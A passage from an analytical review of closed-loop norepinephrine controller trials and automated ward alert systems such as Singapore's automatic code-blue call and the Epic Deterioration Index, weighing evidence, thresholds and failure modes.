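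Neither group had an adverse event, but with only about 20 patients on the controller, the true rate could still be as high as 14%.

Coeckelenbergh and colleagues ran a similar two-hour comparison in 53 patients at two French hospitals. Three quarters of the patients had just had a liver transplant. The target was higher, at 80 to 90 mmHg, and pressure was in that range for a median of 80% of the time with the controller and 42% with the nurses. Pressure was below 80 mmHg for 1% of the time with the controller and 26% with the nurses.

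That reduction was mostly in time spent with pressure in the 70s, which many ICUs would not treat. The median time below 65 mmHg was zero in both groups. Coeckelenbergh and colleagues acknowledge that their target was higher than usual and that nurses used to aiming lower may have needed time to adapt.

The controller also kept average pressure in the upper half of its target range. MAP averaged 88 mmHg with the controller and 84 with the nurses, so the nurses' average was closer to the midpoint of 85 even though their patients' pressure varied more. Pressure was above 90 for 16% of the time with the controller and 14% with the nurses, a difference that could be due to chance.

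No other outcome clearly favoured the controller. Thirteen of its 26 patients had a major complication, compared with 12 of 27 in the nurses' group. Its patients spent a median of 68 hours in intensive care instead of 86, but stays varied so much that the difference could also be due to chance. Two hours of treatment after a seven-hour operation could hardly have changed these outcomes much.

An investigator stayed in the room for safety whenever the controller was running. Three of the researchers part-owned Sironis, the company that developed the controller. Their ownership is a good reason to want a trial by people with no stake in the product, though it doesn't make the pressure readings wrong.

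### Brain injury

After a severe head injury, swelling can raise the pressure inside the skull and squeeze the brain's blood supply. Doctors therefore try to maintain the difference between two pressures:

cerebral perfusion pressure = MAP − pressure inside the skull

Joosten, Rinehart and colleagues (2024), in *Control of mean arterial pressure using a closed-loop system for norepinephrine infusion*, randomised 18 such patients to four hours of control by either the closed-loop system or nurses. Each patient had an individual MAP target meant to give the best perfusion pressure, and the researchers counted anything within 5 mmHg of it as on target. Pressure was on target for an average of 95.8% of the time with the controller and 42.5% with the nurses. It was more than 10 mmHg above target for 22% of the time (53 minutes) with the nurses and never with the controller.

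Time on target also varied much less between patients when the controller was used. The standard deviation was 2 percentage points, compared with 27 with the nurses. Evidently, either some nurses did well and others did badly, or some patients were much harder to control.

This is the most impressive pressure result of the trials, and precision might plausibly matter in brain injury. But the controller controls only MAP. If the pressure inside the skull rises from 15 to 25 mmHg while MAP stays at 80, perfusion pressure falls from 65 to 55 and the dose doesn't change. Someone still has to notice and raise the target. A controller that measured both pressures could raise the target itself, but it would need a limit on how far it could raise MAP to compensate for a swelling brain.

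### During the operation

Two trials in 2021 tested the controller during major surgery. They defined hypotension as a MAP below 90% of the patient's baseline. For a patient whose usual MAP is 95, that threshold is about 85, far above the conventional limit of 65.

By that definition, the 30 patients in *Automated closed-loop versus manually controlled norepinephrine infusion* were hypotensive for 1.6% of the operation with the controller and 15.4% with manual control. Time below 65 mmHg fell from 4.5% with manual control to 0.2% with the controller, or from about 11 minutes to half a minute in a four-hour operation.

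The other trial, with 38 patients, combined the controller with software that advised the anaesthetist when to give fluid. Patients in the computer-assisted group were hypotensive for 1.2% of the operation, compared with 21.5% in the control group. They also received over 40% less norepinephrine, had better blood flow and arrived in the recovery unit with less lactate in their blood. These additional findings are more interesting than the pressure results because they suggest that blood pressure improved without reducing flow. But the fluid software may explain them, since a patient with enough fluid in the circulation needs less vasopressor.

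The computer-assisted group also lost about twice as much blood. The researchers attributed this to chance and noted that more patients in that group had been taking aspirin, but they acknowledged that the trial couldn't rule out that the treatment itself contributed. Higher pressure can make a surgical wound bleed more, but the manual group spent more time well above target, which makes that explanation less likely. A larger trial should record blood loss as a possible harm from the start.

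Throughout each computer-controlled operation, the principal investigator supervised the computers alongside the patient's own anaesthetist. The anaesthetists in the manual group had no part in the study and no colleague watching the pressure with them, so some of the difference between the groups may come from the investigator's added supervision.

### Coming off norepinephrine in septic shock

The oldest trial, *Norepinephrine weaning in septic shock patients by closed loop control*, is the closest to ordinary use. No investigator sat beside the pump, though a study manager was on call day and night, and ICU staff had to approve large dose changes when the infusion rate was high. The fuzzy controller ran until each patient no longer needed norepinephrine, which took a median of 28.5 hours, compared with 57.5 hours in the control group, where doctors adjusted the dose as they saw fit.

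Patients in the fuzzy group spent half as long on norepinephrine, but the other results suggest that they didn't recover twice as fast. Seven patients in each group died within 28 days. The median time on a ventilator was 15 days in the fuzzy group and 20 in the control group, a difference that could easily be chance with 39 patients. Days alive and out of intensive care in the first 28 were slightly worse with the controller (3 compared with 7), which could also be chance.

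A more likely explanation is that doctors were slow to turn the drug down. The controller reviewed the dose every seven minutes, while doctors had other patients to attend to. The unit also had no written rule letting nurses reduce the dose themselves. A controller fixes that problem, but a one-page weaning protocol might fix much of it too. The trial didn't include a group of nurses following one.

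The fuzzy group also received less norepinephrine in total, which the researchers put down partly to wave-like dosing. The published totals are 0.6 and 1.4 micrograms per kilogram, which can't be right. At the rates these patients were receiving when they joined the trial, 0.6 micrograms per kilogram would last about a minute. If the unit should be milligrams, the averages are:

controller: 600 micrograms/kg ÷ 1,710 minutes ≈ 0.35 micrograms/kg per minute

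doctors: 1,400 micrograms/kg ÷ 3,450 minutes ≈ 0.41 micrograms/kg per minute

These figures are rough because each divides one median by another. Still, they suggest that both groups received the drug at similar rates, and that the controller's patients received less of it in total mainly because they stopped receiving it sooner.

### What the pooled results add

Alvarado-Sánchez and colleagues combined these six trials in July 2026. Compared with manual control, closed-loop control increased time in the target range by 33.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 20.4 to 47.5) and reduced time in hypotension by 18.2 points (7.5 to 29.0). Time above target fell by about 10 points, but the confidence interval included zero. The review found no clear difference in norepinephrine dose or adverse events, and no trial found a difference in length of stay.

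The pressure results come from five trials with 176 patients, because the septic shock trial didn't report comparable figures. According to Alvarado-Sánchez and colleagues, all five are perioperative and the septic shock trial is the only one set in intensive care. Their own table shows otherwise:

| Patients | Where the controller ran | Number in the pooled results |
|---|---|---|
| After heart surgery | ICU | 37 |
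| After abdominal surgery | ICU | 53 |
| Severe brain injury | ICU | 18 |
| Abdominal surgery | Operating room | 30 |
| Abdominal or orthopaedic surgery | Operating room | 38 |

Of the 176 patients, 108 (61%) were in intensive care. "Perioperative" is a fair label for the first two groups, who had just left the operating room, but the brain injury trial didn't study surgical patients. The mislabeling matters to anyone deciding whether the evidence applies to an ICU. ICU nurses ran the comparison pumps in three of the five trials, but the pooled pressure results don't cover septic shock, a common reason ICU patients need norepinephrine for days.

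The 18.2-point reduction in hypotension also combines trials that defined hypotension differently. When it was defined as pressure below 65 mmHg, the medians fell by about 11 points in the heart surgery trial and by 4 and 2 points in the two operating-room trials, and they were zero in both groups after abdominal surgery. The pooled figure is larger partly because some trials counted a pressure of 75 or 80 mmHg as low.

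The five trials are also not fully independent, because Joosten and Rinehart worked on all of them and each tested a version of the controller their group developed. The pooled result is good evidence about how that controller performs when its developers use it, but weaker evidence about closed-loop control in general.

Alvarado-Sánchez and colleagues rated the heart surgery and abdominal surgery trials at low risk of bias, the latter because clinicians were blinded. But that blinding covered the operating room staff, before the study period began. The ICU nurses obviously knew whether a computer was running the pump or they were.

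### Why the prediction intervals are so wide

A confidence interval in a meta-analysis describes the average effect across trials. A prediction interval estimates where the true effect would lie in another similar trial, perhaps in a different hospital with different patients. The prediction interval is usually wider because it includes the variation between trials, and it is more useful to a hospital deciding whether to buy a controller.

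For major adverse events, the pooled risk ratio with the controller was 0.73, with a confidence interval of 0.15 to 3.44. The prediction interval, which is the range expected for the risk ratio in a new trial, was 0.00 to 1,607. It is this wide because only three trials reported these events, which is too few to estimate how much the effect varies between trials. The standard formula allows for this by multiplying the standard error by 12.7, compared with about 2 for a large set of trials. The upper limit is therefore not a believable estimate of the risk, and these trials can't predict the risk elsewhere.

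For the pressure results, Alvarado-Sánchez and colleagues describe the prediction intervals only as wide. A rough reconstruction from the published averages, confidence intervals and variation between trials gives a range of about 0 to 70 percentage points for time in target, and from a fall of about 45 points to a rise of about 8 for hypotension. Every trial so far has favoured the controller, so a failure to improve control would be surprising. But a hospital can't count on gaining 34 points, because the gain depends on how good its nurses already are, how narrow the target is and how unstable its patients are.

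The review also rates its confidence in each result. Its "high" rating for the finding on minor adverse events is hard to defend, because the confidence interval runs from 0.46 to 2.53, which allows for about half as many events or two and a half times as many. An earlier meta-analysis by Spataru and colleagues covered closed-loop delivery of several intravenous drugs, including four trials of norepinephrine. It found low or very low certainty for most outcomes, according to the abstract reprinted by IVTeam, and this seems more accurate for anything other than blood pressure itself.

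Chiou and colleagues published another meta-analysis in 2026, with eight trials and 640 patients. Alvarado-Sánchez and colleagues report that it also found more time in range, less hypotension and no clear reduction in vasopressor use. The larger number of patients adds less than it seems to, because many were women having caesareans, a very different group from patients in intensive care. Even if the review included all 215 patients from the six trials above, two thirds of its patients came from other trials. Rinehart and Joosten also co-authored this review.

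### Trials of different pressure targets

None of these trials can show whether closer control saves lives, so the best available evidence comes from trials that randomised patients to different pressures. If death rates changed sharply with MAP, holding it precisely would probably matter. Three trials in shock give the main results:

| Trial | Patients | Lower target | Higher target | Deaths by 90 days (lower, higher) |
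|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEPSISPAM (2014) | 776 with septic shock | 65 to 70 | 80 to 85 | 42.3%, 43.8% |
| 65 Trial (2020) | 2,600 aged 65 or over | 60 to 65 | Usual care | 41.0%, 43.8% |
| OPTPRESS (2025) | 518 aged 65 or over with septic shock | 65 to 70 | 80 to 85 | 28.6%, 39.3% |

The 65 Trial, the British test of "permissive hypotension", is probably the most relevant trial for a controller. Staff let pressure average about 73 mmHg in the usual-care group, compared with about 67 in the lower-target group. The usual-care figure was close to the averages White and colleagues found in Queensland. Patients in the lower-target group received less vasopressor and came off it about five hours sooner. Their death rate was 2.8 percentage points lower, but the confidence interval included no difference.

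A controller set to 65 mmHg would do something similar, because it would remove the margin that nurses leave above the target. If closed-loop control does save lives in older ICU patients, it may therefore do so by giving them less drug rather than by preventing brief dips in blood pressure. The industry usually argues for it on the grounds that it prevents hypotension. The closed-loop trials don't clearly show lower norepinephrine use, but several of them used targets too high to reveal it.

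In OPTPRESS, a Japanese trial, older patients with septic shock did much worse when staff aimed for 80 to 85 mmHg. The difference of nearly 11 points is probably an overestimate, since it comes from a single trial of this size, but its direction agrees with the other two trials. Under manual care, pressure often slips below a target that is set too high, whereas a controller would hold it there almost perfectly. With the controller, Coeckelenbergh and colleagues' patients averaged 88 mmHg against a target of 80 to 90. They had just had surgery and didn't have septic shock, so OPTPRESS doesn't show that this harmed them, but it does show why the target deserves more thought when a machine will enforce it.

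Pooled results don't fully settle how much the target matters. A meta-analysis summarised by NEJM Clinician combined individual records of 3,352 patients from three trials. It found 2.6 percentage points fewer deaths by 90 days with lower targets, a difference that could be due to chance. TheNNT's *Higher Versus Lower Mean Arterial Blood Pressure Targets in Vasodilatory Shock* summarises a 2026 review of four trials with 3,873 patients. Deaths by 28 days were 3.4 percentage points higher with higher targets, but there was no difference by 90 days. Higher targets also caused an abnormal heart rhythm in about one extra patient in 68. Neither analysis suggests that ICU patients in general are dying because their MAP is slightly too low.

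Surgery is similar, with one exception, the INPRESS trial (2017). In that trial, doctors used a continuous norepinephrine infusion to keep systolic pressure within 10% of each patient's usual level. Organ dysfunction occurred in 38% of these patients and 52% of the control group. This result inspired the baseline targets in the closed-loop surgery trials. But the control group received a different drug, ephedrine, in separate injections, so the benefit may not have come from the target alone.

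Later evidence has mostly been negative. ReachMD's *Higher Intraoperative Blood Pressure Targets in Noncardiac Surgery* (2026) describes a meta-analysis of 15 randomised trials in which higher targets did not reduce kidney injury (risk ratio 0.95, confidence interval 0.85 to 1.06) or heart injury, and had no clear effect on deaths. Delirium was less common with higher targets, but the evidence for that was inconclusive.

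These trials tested which pressure to aim for, not how steadily to hold it, so they leave open whether closed-loop control helps patients. A patient whose MAP swings between 50 and 90 can have the same average as one who stays at 70, and may be much worse off. But in trials of the Hypotension Prediction Index, time below 65 mmHg fell by about 20 minutes per operation without a clear benefit to the kidneys. That reduction was larger than the 13 minutes the controller saved after heart surgery. If short dips of this kind were a major cause of organ injury, some sign of it should have appeared by now.

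Closed-loop control could still help answer the question about targets. Coeckelenbergh and colleagues point out that studies of pressure targets have suffered because staff couldn't keep patients in the assigned range. When both groups drift towards the same pressure, a real difference between the targets' effects can go undetected. Controllers would keep the groups' pressures apart, so they might be valuable in research well before anyone can justify using them in routine care.

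### When the goal isn't pressure

Two other trials, TARTARE-2S and ANDROMEDA-SHOCK-2, examined whether MAP should guide treatment so closely. Both compared standard care for septic shock with treatment guided by signs of tissue blood flow. One such sign is how long colour takes to return to a fingertip after a nurse presses it until it turns white. More than three seconds suggests poor blood flow to the skin.

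ANDROMEDA-SHOCK-2, the larger trial, included 1,467 patients and was published in 2025. Staff treated one group using a protocol based on capillary refill time and gave the other usual care. The researchers compared every patient in the protocol group with every patient in the usual-care group, first on survival, then on how long they needed life support, then on length of hospital stay. The protocol patient did better in 48.9% of comparisons and worse in 42.1%, a ratio of 1.16. Death rates were almost identical, at 26.5% and 26.6%, so the advantage came mainly from less time on life support.

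This is better evidence of benefit than any trial of closed-loop norepinephrine has produced, and it came from treatment guided by capillary refill, which staff checked by pressing on a fingertip. A pressure controller could still be useful, because the protocol required staff to keep MAP at a safe level. In one step, for patients with chronic high blood pressure, they raised MAP to 80 to 85 mmHg for an hour and kept it there only if capillary refill improved. A controller would be good at this step because it could reach the trial pressure quickly, hold it steady during the test and then return to the old target. A clinician would examine the patient and decide which pressure was better.

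The protocol also shows how a controller could do harm even while holding blood pressure exactly at its target. If capillary refill is already normal at 62 mmHg, raising the pressure to 65 means giving a drug only to reach the target. The controller could also mask a bleed or a weak heart by keeping the pressure at a steady 70, and poor refill could alert staff to the problem.

### Steadier control as a benefit in itself

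Supporters can reply that automation is worthwhile even if it doesn't save lives, as long as it adjusts the pump more consistently than nurses do and leaves no patient worse off. Nurses are short of time, the task is repetitive, and people lose concentration.

The trials don't show that controllers save nurses much time, though saving time is a reasonable argument for using them. After heart surgery, nurses made 13 dose changes in two hours. If each took 30 seconds (an illustrative figure), the controller would have saved six and a half minutes, or about 5% of the nurse's time. For a stable patient who needs a change every 75 minutes, it would save almost no time.

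The larger gain would come if the nurse could safely leave the bedside for longer. This is also the hardest gain to establish, and several trials could not test it because an investigator was in the room. In those trials, closed-loop control used more staff time than manual control. A fair measurement would compare the total time spent setting up the controller, answering its alarms and checking on it with the time nurses now spend on the pump.

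The case for fewer lapses is stronger. Medians don't show how the worst-off patients fared, and a consistent machine might help those patients most. After heart surgery, a quarter of the manually treated patients spent more than 24% of the two hours, or almost half an hour, below 65 mmHg. With the controller, the equivalent figure was 2.3%, or under three minutes. Long episodes are probably more common on a busy night shift than in a trial. But the septic shock trial, the only one in which the controller routinely ran for more than a few hours at a time, found no significant difference in the number of episodes below 55 mmHg.

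It is also hard to show that no patient is worse off. Suppose 30% of patients die under manual care, and a hospital wants to be confident that the controller raises that rate by no more than two percentage points. By the usual statistical standards, a trial would need about 8,200 patients in each group, even if the true death rates were equal. Six trials with 215 patients can rule out a very large increase in deaths, but not a modest one.

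### How large a mortality trial would have to be

The number of patients a trial needs depends mainly on the size of the difference it is meant to detect:

patients per group = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the death rates in the two groups. The factor 7.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none. Suppose 40% of patients die under manual control, roughly as in the 65 Trial, and closed-loop control lowers this to 35%:

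7.84 × (0.40 × 0.60 + 0.35 × 0.65) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,466 per group

The division by the square of the difference makes smaller benefits very expensive to detect:

| Deaths under manual control | Deaths under closed-loop control | Patients needed in total |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 30% | About 700 |
| 40% | 35% | About 2,900 |
| 40% | 37.4% | About 11,000 |
| 40% | 39% | About 75,000 |

The third row uses the 2.6-point difference between lower and higher pressure targets. Holding the same target more steadily seems unlikely to have a larger effect than changing the target, so a trial would probably need more than 11,000 patients. By comparison, a trial with all 215 patients from the six existing trials would reliably detect only a fall in the death rate from 40% to about 22% or lower, which hardly any intensive care treatment achieves.

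Trials in surgery would need even more patients to detect a difference in deaths, because few surgical patients die. Nobody in the 38-patient trial died within 30 days. Detecting a fall in deaths from 2% to 1.6% would take about 35,000 patients.

Recruitment would be a serious obstacle. Coeckelenbergh and colleagues enrolled 53 patients at two hospitals in about a year. At that pace, 100 hospitals would need just over four years to enroll 11,000 patients. The brain injury trial was even slower, running from December 2019 to July 2021, according to MedPath's copy of the registry entry, and including 18 patients, though the pandemic probably slowed recruitment. A trial of 11,000 patients also couldn't put an investigator in every room, so it couldn't start until there is a controller that ordinary ICU staff can run.

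No closed-loop norepinephrine trial close to this size seems to have reported results by late 2026. The large trials are still testing blood pressure targets. *Effect of individualized versus conventional perioperative blood pressure management* is the protocol for a South Korean trial of 1,896 high-risk surgical patients at five hospitals. Staff keep pressure within 20% of each patient's baseline in one group and use the conventional limits of 65 mmHg for MAP and 90 mmHg for systolic pressure in the other. If individual targets improve outcomes, the case for a machine that can hold them becomes much stronger. If they don't, the closed-loop surgery trials will have shown that machines are excellent at holding pressure at targets patients didn't need.

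A smaller trial could still be informative if it measured more than deaths. ANDROMEDA-SHOCK-2 found an advantage with 1,467 patients by combining survival with time on life support and in hospital. A closed-loop trial could do the same, but it would have to avoid the problem in the septic shock trial, where the controller determined when the drug stopped. Time on a ventilator or a kidney machine would be a safer measure than time on norepinephrine. The controller should also run for as long as the patient needs the drug. Patients in the 65 Trial typically needed vasopressors for 33 to 38 hours, so a two-hour trial covers only about 5% of the treatment. The comparison group should include nurses with a clear written dosing rule, since a hospital could adopt one immediately at almost no cost.

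## Setting up an automatic emergency call

The main example of an automatic emergency call system on the wards is the one at Ng Teng Fong General Hospital in Singapore, which has been running since 1 March 2018. The hospital has published a fairly full account of how it works.

### From the bedside to the team's phones

Before automation, nurses compared each patient's vital signs with a paper list attached to the monitor, typed the readings into the patient's record and pressed the code-blue button if they judged it necessary. Nurses sometimes did not call when they should have. In HIMSS's *Code Blue Intervention in JurongHealth Campus* (2020), a case study that the hospital submitted for a health-technology award, staff attributed this to nurses' varying ability to recognise decline and a culture of reserving the button for cardiac arrests.

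The automated version works like this:

1. A nurse wheels a mobile monitor to the bed, scans the patient's barcode and measures heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure and blood oxygen. This takes about two minutes.
2. The nurse presses "Validate" to confirm the readings, and the monitor sends them to the electronic patient record.
3. Software in the record compares the readings with fixed limits. If any reading is past its limit, the software emails the patient's tower, ward and bed number to two addresses. Clinicians read one mailbox, and an alarm server reads the other.
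4. The alarm server checks its mailbox every ten seconds. When it finds an email, it alerts the code-blue team's phones, which takes another five to seven seconds.
5. Team members acknowledge the call on their phones and run to the bed. The nurse in charge of the ward gets a message that they are coming.

Meanwhile, the bedside monitor sounds its own alarm and prompts the nurse to press the code-blue button. The automatic call goes out whether or not the nurse presses it.

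The hospital says the call reaches the team within 22 seconds and the team reaches the patient in one to three minutes. Lyu and colleagues measured an average of 2.45 minutes from phone alert to arrival in spring 2019. A year later, when staff often had to put on protective equipment first because of the pandemic, the average was 3.50 minutes.

### The limits

| Sign | When the team should come |
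|---|---|
| Breathing rate | Below 8 or above 45 a minute |
| Blood oxygen saturation | Below 80% despite 15 litres of oxygen a minute through a mask |
| Heart rate | Below 40 a minute |
| Systolic pressure | Below 70 mmHg |
| Airway | Obstruction that needs a breathing tube immediately (staff must make this call themselves) |

The hospital's software, which it calls a "proprietary algorithm", applies a fixed rule and uses no machine learning. A systolic pressure of 69 triggers a call and 71 does not, whatever the patient's age, illness or usual pressure. This makes every call easy to explain, but it also means that pressure can fall from 140 to 110 to 80 overnight without triggering one. *Assessing Clinical Impressions of Early Warning Score Integration With the Rapid Response Team* describes this weakness of fixed limits.

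The hospital's specialists chose the limits by consensus. Khan, Lyu and colleagues write in *Impact of implementing novel automated code blue activation system on in-hospital cardiac arrest* (2020) that the criteria still need validation.

One abnormal sign is enough to trigger the call because the hospital worried that a combined score might miss patients who need help at once. It gives the example of a patient who is short of oxygen despite breathing 100% oxygen, and says this patient may score only 3 on the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), a widely used British score. The correct score seems to be 5, since NEWS gives 3 points for an oxygen saturation of 91% or less and 2 more for any extra oxygen. The hospital's worry is still reasonable, because a score of 5 normally leads to an urgent review by ward staff, while the emergency response starts at 7.

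### Twenty-two seconds after a two-hour wait

The system can act only on readings that a nurse has taken. Suppose nurses check a patient every four hours and the patient's blood pressure drops below 70 at a random moment in between. On average, two hours pass before anyone measures it:

average wait = interval between checks ÷ 2

| Average delay in minutes | Checks every 4 hours | Checks every hour |
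|---|---|---|
| Wait for the next check | 120 | 30 |
| Taking the readings | 2 | 2 |
| Automatic call | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Team's run to the bed | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Total | 125 | 35 |

With four-hourly checks, the 22-second call makes up 0.3% of the total delay. Making it instantaneous would save almost no time, while checking hourly would save an hour and a half. The table overstates the delay for patients who look ill, because nurses check them more often and may call without any reading. It is most accurate for patients who seem to be sleeping peacefully at night.

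The code-blue button was already fast once someone pressed it, so an automatic call saves time mostly by removing the hesitation beforehand. For example, if nurses press the button immediately for four of five patients but wait 20 minutes for the fifth, an immediate automatic call would save an average of four minutes per patient, but only the fifth would benefit.

Sensors that patients wear all the time would remove most of the two-hour wait, but no nurse would confirm each reading. If a sensor produced one convincing false reading per patient every 100 days, a full 700-bed hospital (the size of Ng Teng Fong) would have seven false code blues a day. Continuous readings therefore need another check, such as a second abnormal sign or a nurse who looks in first, before they trigger a call that summons five people.

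### Scores that alert a team

Other hospitals alert their teams using scores from models trained on past patients' data. One such score, the Epic Deterioration Index, comes with the electronic record system that Epic sells to many American hospitals. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, a study at Stanford Hospital, describes the index as a logistic regression that combines 31 measures into a score from 0 to 100. The score estimates the risk that a patient will need a rapid response team, move to intensive care, have an arrest or die in hospital.

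A rapid response team visit is thus one of the events the index predicts. Once a hospital uses the index to send the team, an alert can cause the event it predicts, and anyone who later checks the index against that outcome will overestimate its accuracy.

RWJBarnabas Health, a hospital group in New Jersey, connected the index to its rapid response teams. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *RWJBarnabas sees 15% drop in mortality with Epic predictive tool*, a committee first examined how often alerts fired and for whom, adjusted the tool because it was too sensitive, and settled on green, yellow and red bands. A score of 60 or more is red and triggers a text to the team's phones with the main reason for the alert. The group chose to alert the team rather than the bedside nurse or the patient's own doctor to avoid extra paperwork and delay.

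The text alert does not guarantee a visit. RWJBarnabas Health (2026) reports that the share of high-risk hospital stays with a rapid response call rose from 25.3% to 37.5% after the change, so 62.5% still had none. Some of those patients were probably in intensive care or receiving comfort care, and staff may have seen others without recording a formal call. Still, because the team can consider the alert and decide not to act on it, it is closer to a recommendation than to the Singapore system's code blue.

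The index updates every 15 minutes, but an update uses new information only if somebody has entered some. When vital signs are checked every four hours, the computer can process the same blood pressure 16 times between checks. The index still has an advantage over the Singapore limits, because a laboratory result or a nurse's assessment can raise the score before the next set of vital signs.

DeepCARS, a deep-learning program from the South Korean company VUNO, uses four routine vital signs to estimate a ward patient's risk of cardiac arrest within 24 hours. It updates the score only when staff record one of these signs, so a patient's decline can still go unnoticed between checks. *Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Kim, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of the program at three hospitals that had no rapid response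 team. Four of the paper's nine authors worked for VUNO. When the score reached 90, the program displayed an alert to nurses and doctors, but no rule required them to respond. A hospital without a rapid response team can do little more than display an alert, unless it decides in advance which doctor must come.

Cardiac arrest is also hard to predict because it is rare. The three hospitals had 210 ward arrests in 164,761 admissions, or about 1.3 per 1,000. Suppose a very good program flagged 90% of the patients who were going to arrest and only 10% of the others. Among 100,000 patients, it would correctly flag about 115 and wrongly flag about 10,000, so only about one flag in 90 would be right. But many of the wrongly flagged patients would be ill enough to benefit from a visit, so an alert can be useful even if no arrest follows.

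### Choosing the threshold

A lower threshold catches more patients but produces more alarms. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) measured this trade-off in 362,926 hospital stays in the Yale New Haven system. In 16,693 of them, the patient died on the ward or went from there to intensive care.

| Score and threshold | Stays with an alert | Deteriorations caught | Stays with an alert for each one caught | Median warning |
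|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epic index, 41 | 33.5% | 82.0% | 8.9 | 31 hours |
| Epic index, 54 | 10.5% | 53.7% | 4.2 | 1 hour |
| NEWS, 5 | 31.8% | 84.2% | 8.2 | 31 hours |
| NEWS, 7 | 14.2% | 67.3% | 4.6 | 8 hours |
| eCART, 97 | 12.9% | 76.1% | 3.7 | 11 hours |

Raising the Epic threshold from 41 to 54 removed alerts from 83,475 stays and missed 4,718 more deteriorations, or about 18 fewer patients to visit for each additional patient missed. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what else the team would do with the time saved.

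The one-hour warning at a threshold of 54 understates how early the index flags the deteriorations it catches, because Edelson and colleagues counted each missed deterioration as zero hours of warning. More than nine in ten of the deteriorations it caught came with at least an hour's notice. The main problem at this threshold is that the index missed 46% of deteriorations.

NEWS, which a nurse can add up on paper, did better than the Epic index at both thresholds. At the lower one, it caught slightly more patients with slightly fewer alerts. eCART, a machine-learning score, did best overall, though some of the researchers have ties to it. A learned score doesn't always beat a simple one, which matters especially to a hospital whose staff already record NEWS.

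Thresholds also transfer poorly between patient populations. Stanford chose 65 for the Epic index because precision and recall were both 20% at that level when predicting events 6 to 18 hours ahead, so four in five alerts were false and four in five events went unflagged. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* lists a study in which 74% of alerts at a threshold of 69 were correct. All the patients in that study had COVID-19, and so many of them deteriorated that an alert was likely to be correct. On an ordinary surgical ward, a much smaller share of alerts at the same threshold would be correct.

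One way to choose an alert threshold is to start from the number of visits staff can make. For a hospital with 40,000 admissions a year, the Yale figures imply alerts for about 37 new patients a day at a threshold of 41, and 11 or 12 at a threshold of 54. If each visit takes 20 minutes, staff would spend about 12 hours a day on visits at the lower threshold and just under four at the higher one. Lyu and colleagues counted 34 genuine code blues from 9,725 admissions in three months of 2019, about one every three days. The Singapore limits have to be extreme because each call takes five people away from other patients.

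The hospital later added an alert for less extreme cases, called Code Red. It goes to experienced ICU nurses who visit the wards, and is triggered, for example, when a patient scores above 10 on NEWS2, the updated version of NEWS. Peh reports in *Advancing critical care through automation* that only 8% of flagged patients needed a move to intensive care or a high-dependency unit, and credits early treatment on the ward. But many of the flagged patients might not have needed a move anyway. Either way, sending one nurse first is a sensible use of staff when most alerts don't end in a transfer.

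### When the system should stay silent

Hospitals also block alerts that would be pointless or unwelcome. *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the New Jersey system sends no text if the patient is already receiving ICU-level care or comfort care, or has had a rapid response or sepsis alert in the past six hours. DIHI, Duke University's health innovation institute, describes a similar six-hour pause after each page. These pauses prevent repeated alerts, which staff would soon learn to ignore.

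A pause can delay the alert for a new problem. Suppose a patient triggers a sepsis alert at 8 a.m., gets antibiotics, and starts bleeding from a stomach ulcer at 9 a.m. Under the six-hour rule, the index can't trigger a text to the team about the bleeding until 2 p.m. A safer rule would end the pause early if the score rose sharply or a vital sign crossed a peri-arrest limit.

In Singapore, a doctor can place an order called "No Automated Code Blue Activation", for example for a dying patient who does not want resuscitation. The system then records abnormal readings without alerting the team. If the doctor forgets to place the order, five people arrive to resuscitate a patient who had refused it. The hospital counts such calls as false activations.

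The opposite error, failing to call for a patient who wants help, is harder to notice and more dangerous. A patient may refuse chest compressions but still want treatment for choking or a severe infection. Lyu and colleagues write that a "Do Not Resuscitate" order switches off the automatic call, which would leave such a patient without it. The case study describes a separate order for switching off the call, which is the better design because it makes the doctor decide about emergency help and resuscitation separately. An order can also stay in place after the reason for it has gone, so it should expire or be reviewed whenever the patient's treatment plan changes.

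### Where the call can fail

A nurse who confirms an inaccurate reading from a loose finger probe, or types a systolic pressure of 60 when it was 160, triggers an unnecessary emergency call. The barcode prevents readings from going into the wrong patient's record, but it doesn't help if the probe is loose.

The log of calls doesn't show when a call should have been made but wasn't. A nurse who gets a systolic pressure of 68 may doubt it, repeat the measurement and accept a 72, which is often good practice. But a nurse who is afraid of calling the team for nothing can also put off pressing "Validate", just as nurses used to put off pressing the code-blue button. A hospital could look for this by comparing the readings each monitor took with those that nurses confirmed.

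No automatic limit covers a sudden drop in consciousness that threatens the patient's airway, or massive bleeding from a breathing hole in the neck. The first accounted for 14 of the 53 peri-arrest calls that Lyu and colleagues counted over two three-month periods, and the second for one, so for at least 28% of calls the hospital still depended on someone noticing and pressing the button. The limits also don't include a maximum heart rate, so a rate of 180 beats a minute doesn't trigger a call until another sign gets bad enough.

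The system's inability to detect some emergencies matters more if nurses come to assume that a patient is safe because it hasn't called. Training should make clear which emergencies the system cannot detect, and the list should be posted on the monitor where the paper limits used to be.

The email lists the bed number from the patient's record. If a porter has moved the patient and nobody has updated the record, the team runs to the old bed. The team can then find the patient only by the bedside alarm or with help from the nurse beside the patient.

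More than 60 servers and controllers support the system. If 60 machines all had to work and each was available 99.9% of the time, the system would be down about 6% of the time, or three weeks a year. The hospital's diagrams mark the main servers as "high availability", which normally means that a spare takes over when one fails. A spare doesn't help much when both machines have the same fault, as can happen after a bad software update.

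The system tests itself every day, so a fault that starts just after a test could go unnoticed for almost 24 hours unless staff or the equipment monitoring detect it sooner. The code-blue button still works if the record or the email server fails, but its calls use the same alarm server, wireless network and phones as the automatic ones, so a backup needs a separate route. Resuscitation Council UK's *Adult advanced life support guidelines* recommend a standard telephone number, 2222, for cardiac arrest calls in every hospital. This number would work as the backup if the telephones don't depend on the same network. If no confirmation from the team appears within a minute, the call may have failed and the nurse in charge should phone.

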